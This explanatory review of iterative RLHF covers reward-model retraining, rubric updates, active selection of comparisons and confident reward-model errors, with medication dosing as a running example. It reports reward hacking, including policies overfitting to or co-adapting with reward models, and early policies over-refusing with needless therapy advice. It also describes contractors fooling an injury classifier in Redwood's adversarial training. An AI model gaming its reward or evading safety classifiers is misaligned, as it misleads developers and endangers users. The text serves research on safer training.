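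The researchers attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy may write nearly the same thing every time, and a better reward model can't help much if the policy no longer produces the better answer.

Some recent systems restart in this way. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model that operates computers. Its developers start every supervised training run from the same checkpoint so that improvements carry over through the data and not through "inherited optimization drift". Restarting also helps in safety-critical work because it discards the policy parameters produced by a bad round. The comparisons from that round stay in the pool, so any mistaken labels can still affect later rounds.

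### Weekly retraining with human labellers

Wolf and colleagues' labeller was correct by definition because its judgements were also the reference standard, whereas human labellers get tired, disagree and miss errors. The models were tiny, and none of the tasks concerned safety. Evidence from larger models and human labellers comes mostly from companies, which have usually changed several things at once.

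*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes roughly weekly rounds at Anthropic, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to recent policies and chose between two replies at each turn. In each round, the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. They kept several versions of the policy in use at once, partly because they expected a single trained policy's replies to vary too little.

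Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from this process to one trained on a fixed dataset. But the newer policies also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test of two policies that differed only in their data. They trained one using about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset, and the other using the same number drawn equally from the original data, from replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This test is stronger evidence for fresh comparisons than Wolf and colleagues' experiment because people supplied the labels and judged the results, but it covered only helpfulness.

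Bai and colleagues also measured how often their final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on comparisons kept out of training. Agreement was 74% for the original data, 70% for the replies picked by a reward model and 67% for the weekly rounds. They concluded that good replies are harder to tell apart. A developer should therefore expect accuracy to fall from round to round even if the reward model is improving.

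Retraining did not fix a flaw in the question labellers were asked. In the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two replies. Earlier in the project, many policies had responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated advice to seek therapy or other professional help. The researchers explained that the comparisons showed the model what to avoid but included no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request. They planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead.

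Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger version of the process. The developers collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. They warned that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly without examples from the latest policy. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing.

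For safety comparisons, labellers also recorded whether each answer was safe. These labels showed that both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, which comparisons alone could not have shown.

During reinforcement learning, the policy's reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers, so an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could often receive a reward based only on helpfulness.

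Llama 2 also shows that discarding old material can weaken a model's abilities. The third version of the policy trained only on outputs from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers then added the best outputs from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, though they give no figures. Developers might not notice as easily if a model stopped asking about kidney function, unless somebody tested for it.

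The developers checked progress in several ways. They included the previous policy's outputs in the next labelling batch, so they could compare old and new without a separate round of labelling. They also scored outputs with a second, more general reward model and saw no sign that the two reward models were diverging. GPT-4 favoured the final policy over ChatGPT by a smaller margin than Meta's own reward models did. Human evaluators, using a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, which is close to parity.

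*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each version started again from Llama 3.1 and used reward models trained on the accumulated data. Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch increased user engagement in week-long randomised tests.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. Depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model, and decided to keep the win rate on user prompts below 65% in future, ideally at 60%. A ceiling like this gives a warning that is easy to check, but Meta derived the number from a few versions of one product. Engagement is also a poor guide to the quality of medical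 advice, since users may enjoy a confident wrong answer.

### When new comparisons fail to correct the reward model

If every output has the same fault, comparing outputs gives no information about it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes an example from an experiment in which the researchers pooled comparisons and restarted the policy, as Wolf and colleagues had. In the original comparisons, an unwanted bias was more common in the preferred answers, and the first policies learned to show it almost every time. For the next round, the researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them.

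In most of the new pairs, both answers had the bias. These pairs did not train the reward model to penalise it, but they diluted the older pairs that rewarded it. The bias grew less in later rounds, but overall quality also improved less. For dosing advice, this suggests that developers should include some outputs from other sources, so that labellers see correct answers alongside a mistake the policy always makes. The Llama 2 developers similarly took the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model.

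Fresh outputs are also of limited use if the same flawed source labels them every round. Dong and colleagues built an open version of the loop that used a preference model trained beforehand on public datasets to label outputs, because human feedback was too expensive. Since the same model labelled the new outputs in every round, a policy could still learn to exploit that model's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns more generally that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle into a less visible form of reward hacking.

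A stronger objection is that retraining on the policy's own outputs can make the reward model worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy determines which outputs the next reward model will learn from. Ordinary training ignores this influence and optimizes only for the current scores. They show that a policy that accounted for it would avoid overrated outputs, since the next reward model would probably give them lower scores.

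One proposal is to add a correction to the reward. In its simplest form, the correction is proportional to the change in an output's score between the last two reward models. If retraining lowered the score from 3 to 2.4, the correction reduces the reward by a further amount proportional to 0.6, on the assumption that the output is still overrated.

The researchers tested this with a 1-billion-parameter policy over 500 short rounds. Another language model then compared the corrected policy with the ordinary one on 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, and the model preferred the corrected policy in 54.6% of the rest. A version with access to the simulated labeller's true preferences won 63.2%.

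This result shows that ordinary retraining can be improved, but it does not show that retraining is worse than keeping a fixed reward model, because the experiment did not test one. In separate simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger one substantially improved ordinary retraining. In the language-model experiment, the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer to save computation, so the experiment may have exaggerated the problem.

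### Retraining from scratch or updating

Training a new reward model on all comparisons takes more compute as they accumulate. If a hospital's developers add 1,000 comparisons a week and train from scratch each week, the reward model processes 1,000 comparisons in the first week and 52,000 in the last week of the year. The total for the year is about 1.38 million, even with a single pass each week. If they update the existing model with only the new comparisons, the total is 52,000.

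The difference is larger when rounds are small. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a version of the loop that adds one comparison per round and refits the reward model to all the data collected so far. *CoRe* (2026) comes closer to continuous updating by repeatedly refitting a reward model for video generation to the generator's current samples.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, a paper they later retitled *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, propose a method that uses each comparison once and then discards it. Their starting point is an update that chooses new parameters θ to minimise:

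loss on the new comparison + (1/2η) · ‖θ − θ_old‖²_H

The second term penalises changes to the old parameters θ_old, and η sets how large a change is acceptable. The matrix H summarises how strongly past comparisons constrain each direction of change. If hundreds of comparisons have established that weekly dosing is better, changing the parameters that represent this preference incurs a large penalty. Parameters that past comparisons barely constrain can change freely. Li and colleagues approximate the first term so that they can calculate the new parameters with a formula instead of searching for them.

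The time per update and the total storage then stay constant, however many comparisons came before. The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, which in practice means training only the last layer of a language model. If those features do not distinguish a weekly dose from a daily one, the reward model cannot learn the difference from any number of updates. Training only the last layer also limits the reward model's capacity, and Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was most likely when capacity was limited.

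Developers of a medical system would probably want to keep the old comparisons anyway, because dosing guidance changes and experts sometimes discover that an earlier label was wrong. If developers have kept the data, they can correct the label and retrain, but a one-pass update offers no simple way to remove the wrong label's effect. Expert time is also likely to cost more than retraining a small reward model. All four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' experiment took about 35 hours on one graphics processor for each seed and configuration, excluding the final scoring. The argument for one-pass updating is strongest when comparisons arrive continuously from many users.

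### Rewriting a rubric

When the reward comes from a rubric, developers can respond to new failures by changing the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automated this at every training step. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers, and a control policy, either the starting model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. A language model compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric does not cover into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones. A grader then scores the answers against the extended rubric.

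The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on general and scientific questions. On validation questions with rubrics written by scientific experts, the score rose from 39.2% with human criteria alone to 41.5% after adding criteria invented by comparing pairs of answers. Inventing criteria from single answers gave 40.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on comparing pairs. On a harder science test, however, the single-answer method lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 33.6%, while comparing pairs raised it to 38.1%.

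The largest improvement was on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, where the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. When corrected for answer length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers seem to explain much of the gain. This is a familiar problem with rubric rewards.

A formal result in the paper supports adding criteria by showing that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. But it assumes that the existing criteria are correct and that the ideal rubric contains all of them. It does not show that a language model will find the missing criteria, or that the ones it adds will be right.

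One of the paper's own examples shows the danger. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues say the rubric misses desirable additions, such as the statement that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would train the policy to repeat an error.

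The method also depends on differences between answers. Under its instructions, the language model must base each criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge. If both answers wrongly recommend taking methotrexate every day, the comparison is unlikely to produce a criterion that requires the correct schedule. Developers could have a pharmacist approve new criteria in batches and add any that are missing, but this would slow updates.

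*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies a similar idea to an ordinary learned reward model. During training, a language model reads the policy's outputs, focusing on those currently being reinforced, and describes any new reward hacks as criteria to penalise. A judge then checks later outputs against these criteria. Such penalties could supply the negative criteria that were scarce in the medical rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied. They are better suited to visible habits, such as padding or self-praise, than to errors such as a plausible but wrong dose, because the language model would have to identify the dose as wrong before it could write a penalty.

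## Choosing which outputs people should label

A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each comparison can judge 12 pairs of dosing answers in an hour, while a policy can generate thousands, so developers have to choose which pairs to show the pharmacist. The simplest method is to choose at random. In active learning, developers instead give every candidate pair an acquisition score, an estimate of how much labeling that pair would improve the reward model, and have people label the highest-scoring pairs.

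Choosing comparisons carefully could save a lot of labeling work, because each one is slow to collect and provides little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work (Gleave and Irving, 2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*).

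### Three pairs and four reward models

Suppose developers train four reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. For each new pair of answers about methotrexate, every model predicts the probability that a pharmacist would prefer the first answer.

| | Predictions of the four models | Mean | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
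| Pair 2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.40 bits |
| Pair 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 bits |

In pair 1, both outputs recommend the correct weekly dose in slightly different words. In pair 2, the outputs recommend different dose reductions for a patient with weak kidneys. In pair 3, output A is long and confidently worded, while output B is short.

The simplest acquisition score, often called uncertainty sampling, ranks pairs by how close the mean prediction is to 50%. Pairs 1 and 2 tie for first place, and pair 3 comes last. This score doesn't distinguish between two causes of a 50% prediction. The reward model may not have learned enough, which is epistemic uncertainty and would shrink with more labels. Or people may be evenly split, in which case 50% is the right prediction and another label adds almost nothing. For example, if a hundred pharmacists would divide evenly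 over the wording in pair 1, the four models already predict that correctly.

Disagreement within the ensemble separates the two cases. The score is the variance of the predictions:

variance = average of (prediction − mean prediction)²

For pair 2, the predictions differ from the mean by 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The squares are 0.16, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, and their average, the variance, is 0.125. The variance for pair 1 is zero, so the pharmacist receives pair 2. Whichever output the pharmacist picks, two of the four models will have predicted the other one, and retraining will correct them.

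Expected information expresses the same idea in bits. It uses entropy, H(p), which measures how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

expected information = H(mean prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the pharmacist's choice. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developers knew which model was right. For pair 2, the first term is 1 bit and the second, averaged across the models, is 0.60 bits, so a label should provide about 0.40 bits of information about which model is right. For pair 1, both terms are 1 bit, so a label should provide no information about which model is right.

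Pair 3 ranks last or joint last on all three scores, so with a limited budget nobody will label it. Skipping it is sensible if the models are right, but suppose output A contains a dangerous dose and a pharmacist would choose B. The loss on that label would be about 3.0, compared with 0.69 for either choice in pair 1, and retraining on it would change the models a great deal. The scores cannot reflect this, because developers calculate them from the models' own predictions, and all four models are wrong in the same way. Without a label, the next set of reward models will probably repeat the error, so developers need other methods to find such confident errors.

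### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Developers can also calculate the value of a label without an ensemble if the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. For a pair with predicted probability p and a feature difference Δφ, Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label would determine the weights:

information = p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 50% and 0.0475 when it is 95%, so a nearly certain comparison counts about a fifth as much as an evenly split one. The rest of the formula is a matrix that records which features differ between the outputs and by how much. Two almost identical answers have a feature difference near zero, so labeling them provides little information even if the prediction is exactly 50%.

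A D-optimal design adds up these matrices over all the labelled pairs and chooses new pairs to maximize the logarithm of the sum's determinant. A larger determinant means that a smaller range of weights fits the data. Suppose a reward model has just two features, whether an answer specifies weekly dosing and whether it asks about kidney function. Past comparisons have supplied 10 units of information about the dosing feature and 1 unit about the kidney feature, so the determinant is 10. A new comparison in which the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred adds 0.25 units to the feature it tests. This would raise the determinant to 10.25 for a dosing pair or 12.5 for a kidney pair, so the kidney pair goes to the pharmacist.

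This also discourages repetition within a batch, since each further kidney comparison adds proportionally less than the one before. Ranking pairs by variance does not discourage repetition and could fill a whole batch with near-copies of pair 2. However, Liu and colleagues note that these designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model. Researchers have not fully studied how good the approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

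### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Training several large reward models in every round takes a lot of compute. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train one model and estimate uncertainty only in its last layer, which has about 512 parameters. They measure how steeply the loss rises as each parameter moves away from its trained value. If the loss barely rises, many values fit the comparisons about equally well and the uncertainty is large. They can draw several sets of parameters from the values that fit and treat each set as a member of an ensemble. Their language-model test used a policy and reward model based on a network of only 70 million parameters.

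Zhou and Biyik keep a similar estimate for a small set of directions that run through the whole network, and update it after every comparison. On simulated control tasks, this method learned at least as much from each label as four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and it ran much faster. Both shortcuts depend on the important uncertainty lying in the part of the network they track.

### A tenfold saving with a simulated labeller

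The largest reported saving in labels for language models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 varied prompts, including writing, coding and mathematics. They simulated the human labellers with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each pair of responses, this model calculated a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then drew a choice at random with that probability.

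The researchers compared four methods:

- Offline training collects every comparison from the starting policy, trains one reward model, and then optimises the policy.
- Periodic training collects 25,600 comparisons at a time from the latest policy. After each batch it retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all the comparisons so far.
- Online training updates both models after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses and the labeller compares two of them, picked at random.
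- Information-directed exploration works like online training but sends the labeller the most disputed of the 120 possible pairs, meaning the one with the highest variance across an ensemble.

The ensemble has 100 members that share one large network, so it adds less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member contains a small network with fixed random weights and another that learns. The learning network can cancel out the random one where there are comparisons to train on. Elsewhere, the random network's effect remains and the members disagree.

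In one of the paper's examples of this selection, the prompt asks whether a remark about water-rich foods expresses a positive or negative sentiment. The least disputed pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing and leave a labeller nothing of substance to decide. The most disputed pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the labeller has to judge which sentiment is correct.

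Before they could measure the benefit, the researchers had to solve another problem. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier policy avoided the worst of this, but gave up some performance. The fix was a small constant, ε, added to the signal that trains the policy:

signal for a response = P(it beats the other response) − 1/2 + ε

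Without ε, the signals for the two responses in a pair cancel. If one has a 70% chance of winning, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2, so training discourages one response as strongly as it encourages the other. With an ε of 0.01, the signals become +0.21 and −0.19. Asghari and colleagues show that this prevents the collapse but do not analyse why. One possible reason is that making a bad response less likely does not determine what the policy will write instead.

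Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the performance of offline training with 200,000. Performance here means how often the simulated labeller preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's on 1,000 new prompts.

Active selection explains only part of this tenfold saving, because the offline method also lacked fresh outputs and frequent updates. Information-directed exploration also beat online training with random pairs, which is the fairer baseline, but the paper gives the saving in labels only relative to offline training. The task was also easier with the simulated labeller than it would be with people, partly because the labeller's choices exactly followed the formula built into the reward model.

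The paper's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold reduction in comparisons, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's results and extended both curves to predict that a million actively chosen comparisons would match a billion offline ones. No run used more than 200,000 comparisons. The fitted formula requires performance to keep rising towards a 100% win rate, so the prediction would fail if either method levelled off at a lower rate.

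### When disagreement does not predict error

Gleave and Irving had tried a similar approach on human comparisons of summaries. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on 4,096 comparisons. To choose each comparison, they drew 16 at random from a large labelled dataset and kept the one with the highest acquisition score. They tested scores based on how close the predicted preference was to 50%, on variance within an ensemble, and on Thompson sampling, which picks one ensemble member at random and selects the item it scores highest. Over five random seeds, none of these did significantly better than choosing at random.

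To find out why, they needed the true probability for each pair, not just one person's choice. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, treated its predictions as the true probabilities, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from them. They then checked whether the ensembles disagreed most on the pairs where they were most wrong. The rank correlation was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at best 0.36 for an ensemble of 42, so even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

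The researchers suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. In the worked example, this would turn many cases like pair 2 into cases like pair 3, where every member makes the same mistake. The closeness-to-50% score often favoured pairs on which labellers were simply divided, because how much people disagreed varied greatly from pair to pair.

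The members of Asghari and colleagues' ensemble also share one pretrained network, so shared pretraining does not always prevent active selection from helping. The fixed random networks may have kept the members different enough. Asghari and colleagues could also generate 16 new responses to each prompt from their policy, whereas Gleave and Irving could choose only from existing pairs. Gleave and Irving say this restriction may have led them to underestimate the benefit of active learning.

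### Retraining the model that selects

In a retraining loop, the reward model that chooses the next pairs changes every round. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tested active selection with a fixed selector and then with a retrained one. The reward models scored each step of a solution to a maths problem, and a larger reward model supplied the labels.

In "Let's Verify Step by Step", Lightman et al. (2023) trained a small reward model on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they selected for labelling, 80% had high scores but wrong final answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring ones that remained. They estimated that this was 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions at random. The gain was slightly smaller than expected for the largest training set, which used 200 of the 1,000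 solutions to each problem. Their best explanation was that the selected solutions lacked variety.

When they retrained the selector on all the labels collected so far, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help but had no concrete evidence for it. Asghari and colleagues have since updated a selector after every 64 comparisons with good results, so the instability is avoidable, but it is still a reason to check each new selector before relying on its choices.

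The method also had the advantage that a program could check the final answers, so the researchers knew that every high-scoring wrong solution contained a mistake the selector had missed. Medical developers usually lack this advantage, because only an expert can tell whether most dosing advice is wrong.

### Random selection with recent models

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active selection with more recent policies of up to 7 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their active method chose the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which DPO calculates from the policy's probabilities. Several automatic judges, ranging from a small reward model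 to GPT-5, supplied the labels.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that random samples work well because a modern policy's own responses are already informative enough.

Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. Training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy for harmlessness with random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points under one judge and 12.4 under another, and some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point under both judges. For a safety-critical system, preventing an occasional collapse could matter more than raising average performance. But the effect was much smaller in the stronger policies, and the study tested only one active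 selection method and only general-purpose prompts.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

The choice of acquisition score can matter more than the choice between active and random selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on the same prompts. Thirty open models answered each prompt, an ensemble estimated the quality of every answer, and a language model judged the pair that each score selected. The researchers then used these comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

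The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| How the method chooses a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
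| A likely best and a likely worst answer | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that the estimates allow | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random selection for fine-tuning and not clearly better for the reward model. Choosing pairs of strong answers was worse than random for both. The methods that selected pairs with a large gap did much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in labeling was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the benchmark score from a complete dataset collected without active selection.

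Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear difference in quality gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two similar answers. Variance and gap scores serve different purposes, so this doesn't contradict the case for pair 2. Variance estimates how much a label would reduce the reward model's uncertainty, while a gap score is used to find a good example and a bad one to train on. A gap score could rank pair 3 first, because all four models predict a clear winner, and a pharmacist would then have a chance to catch the error.

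Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but without the same success. One likely reason is that their pairs came from a single policy, whose answers to a prompt may all be similar in quality, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair answers from weak and strong models. For a medical system, this is another argument for including outputs from outside the current policy. However, because the judge was a language model, it is unclear how well the result would hold with expert labels.

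### What the guarantees cover

Most theoretical guarantees for active selection describe the worst case, so they are of little use for estimating how many labels a particular set of pairs needs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) provide what they describe as the first guarantee that depends on the pairs being compared. Their goal is to predict the preferred output correctly for every pair in a fixed set, with high probability.

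They start from a confidence interval for the difference in score between the two outputs. If the interval for one pair runs from 0.5 to 4.5, it is wide, but output A wins anywhere within it, so the developers can stop labelling that pair. If the interval for another pair runs from −0.3 to 0.7, it is narrower, but the winner is still unknown. D-optimal designs, and the related G-optimal designs that reduce the largest uncertainty in any prediction, ignore where an interval lies. Zhao and Jun's simpler method therefore uses a different score:

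remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − size of the estimated difference

The wide interval scores 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the narrow one scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the narrow one gets the next label.

The new score can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a reward model has to learn d separate preferences, all of them clear except one, where the true difference is a small number ε. A G-optimal method spreads its labels over all the preferences, so the number it needs grows like d/ε². The new score needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

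A second, more complex algorithm provides the guarantee for arbitrary sets of pairs. The main term in its bound on the number of labels is within a constant factor of the fewest that any method could need. That factor is about 13 if people prefer one output in the clearest pair with 99% probability. The algorithm must also collect new labels on the selected pairs at the end, because the confidence intervals are not valid when earlier answers influenced which pairs to label. For a related reason, actively selected comparisons are not a fair test of the reward model.

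The proofs assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that no pair is an exact tie. They also count every wrong prediction equally. As a result, most labels go to the pairs closest to a tie, which in dosing advice may be two acceptable ways of phrasing a warning. Developers would need to weight pairs by the harm a wrong choice could cause, and the guarantee does not cover that weighting.

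Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change what the policy writes instead of filtering its outputs afterwards. During training, the policy earns a bonus for outputs whose features appear in few past comparisons. In the simplest case, the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a feature with 100 comparisons earns about a tenth as much as a feature with one. Their guarantee limits the policy's total shortfall against the best possible policy to an amount that depends on the comparisons actually collected.

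But it assumes that the policy's outputs keep varying along every feature. Wolf and colleagues found that long training can leave a policy producing nearly the same output every time, which would break this assumption just when exploration is most needed.

### When active selection should beat random selection

Active selection helps most when there are a few informative pairs among many routine ones. At the 0.4% error rate used earlier, 10,000 methotrexate answers would include 40 that confuse weekly with daily dosing, and a pharmacist who checks 100 at random will find 0.4 of them on average. If an acquisition score places half of the errors among its top 500 answers, a random 100 of those 500 will contain 4 on average. If the score is unrelated to error, the average will again be about 0.4. If the reward models are confident that the wrong answers are good, the errors will rank last and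 the pharmacist will probably find none, which is worse than random selection.

Active learning depends mainly on the acquisition score tracking the reward model's real errors. Developers can test this by having experts label a few hundred random pairs and checking whether the reward model was wrong more often on the pairs with high acquisition scores. They should keep labeling some random pairs in every round, because a score that worked in round 1 may stop working as the policy changes.

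Active learning is also worthwhile only when labelling takes longer than the calculation used to choose the pairs. Suppose a cycle with randomly chosen pairs takes one minute with an automatic judge. A method that takes twenty times as long adds 19 minutes, which is hard to justify. But if a pharmacist labels 64 pairs at five minutes each, the labelling takes more than five hours, and another 19 minutes hardly matters. The overhead that Oh and colleagues measured is therefore a weaker objection to active learning in medicine than in their own experiments.

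None of the large savings were measured on medical answers labelled by experts. A developer could measure the benefit by splitting one round's labelling budget in half, selecting outputs actively for one half and at random for the other, and training a reward model on each. If the model trained on actively selected outputs is no better on the validation set, random selection is the safer choice because it is simpler and has no systematic blind spots.

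## Finding errors the reward model is confident about

Uncertainty-based active learning tends to miss mistakes like the one imagined for the third pair in the four-model example, where every reward model confidently prefers an answer with a dangerous dose. Researchers call confident but wrong predictions "unknown unknowns". *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of an image classifier that learned from photographs of light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs, then confidently labelled light-furred dogs as cats. These mistakes are harmful because people take few precautions against predictions that look certain.

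More labels don't necessarily solve the problem if the examples to label are chosen by uncertainty. In a small demonstration in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach* (2020), uncertainty sampling found one boundary between two classes and kept choosing points near it. It would turn to a region with no labels, where its predictions were unreliable, only after using up all the other points. A reward model that has wrongly learned "longer is better" could behave the same way. It would be unsure only about answers of similar length, so pharmacists would review those and never test the rule.

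### Errors that ensemble members share

An ensemble can flag a confident error only if its members disagree about it. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how often members disagree about such errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each one into five reward models. This let them compare reward models that shared pretraining with ones that did not.

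All the reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on validation data, but their scores differed on answers that one of them had rated highest among many samples. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate these answers too, while those with different pretraining scored them significantly lower. The usual ensemble, which saves compute by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times, therefore repeats many of its members' mistakes.

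Pretraining the ensemble's models separately helped. Summaries picked by an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

But even separately pretrained models shared some errors. In the human comparisons on helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In another task, which rewarded factual consistency, policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which in dosing advice would mean leaving out the dose.

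Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every member makes the same error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. Enlarging an ensemble removes independent errors, but if the members share a bias, the resulting policy is optimized for the biased average.

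### One dangerous answer in 2,000

Random sampling doesn't depend on the reward model's confidence, but it needs a great many labels to find rare errors. If a policy gives one dangerous answer in 2,000, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none is:

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

Developers would need to sample about 6,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. At five minutes each, a pharmacist would need 500 hours to review them, and a single example may improve the reward model very little. At the same rate, a service that gives a million answers a month would give about 500 dangerous ones.

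Confident errors matter less when they are common or do little harm. An error in one answer in 20 would appear about 50 times in the same sample of 1,000. The worst case is an error that random sampling misses because it is rare, that active learning misses because the reward model is confident, and that could kill someone even if it happened only once.

*Facility Locations Utility* suggests directing the search to places where a model is wrong more often than its confidence implies. If a reward model has 95% confidence in its choice on each of 100 dosing pairs, pharmacists should disagree with about five of those choices. If they disagree with 20, the model is overconfident about dosing, and developers should label more dosing pairs despite its high confidence.

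### People who hunt for failures

Developers can also pay people to provoke failures instead of waiting for them. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In the deliberately simple task, a language model added one sentence to a story excerpt, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. The classifier filtered outputs and did not train a policy, but the researchers retrained it in rounds, much as developers retrain a reward model.

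In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. In each round, people labelled the new examples, and the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

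The main gain was that contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the original. The average time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

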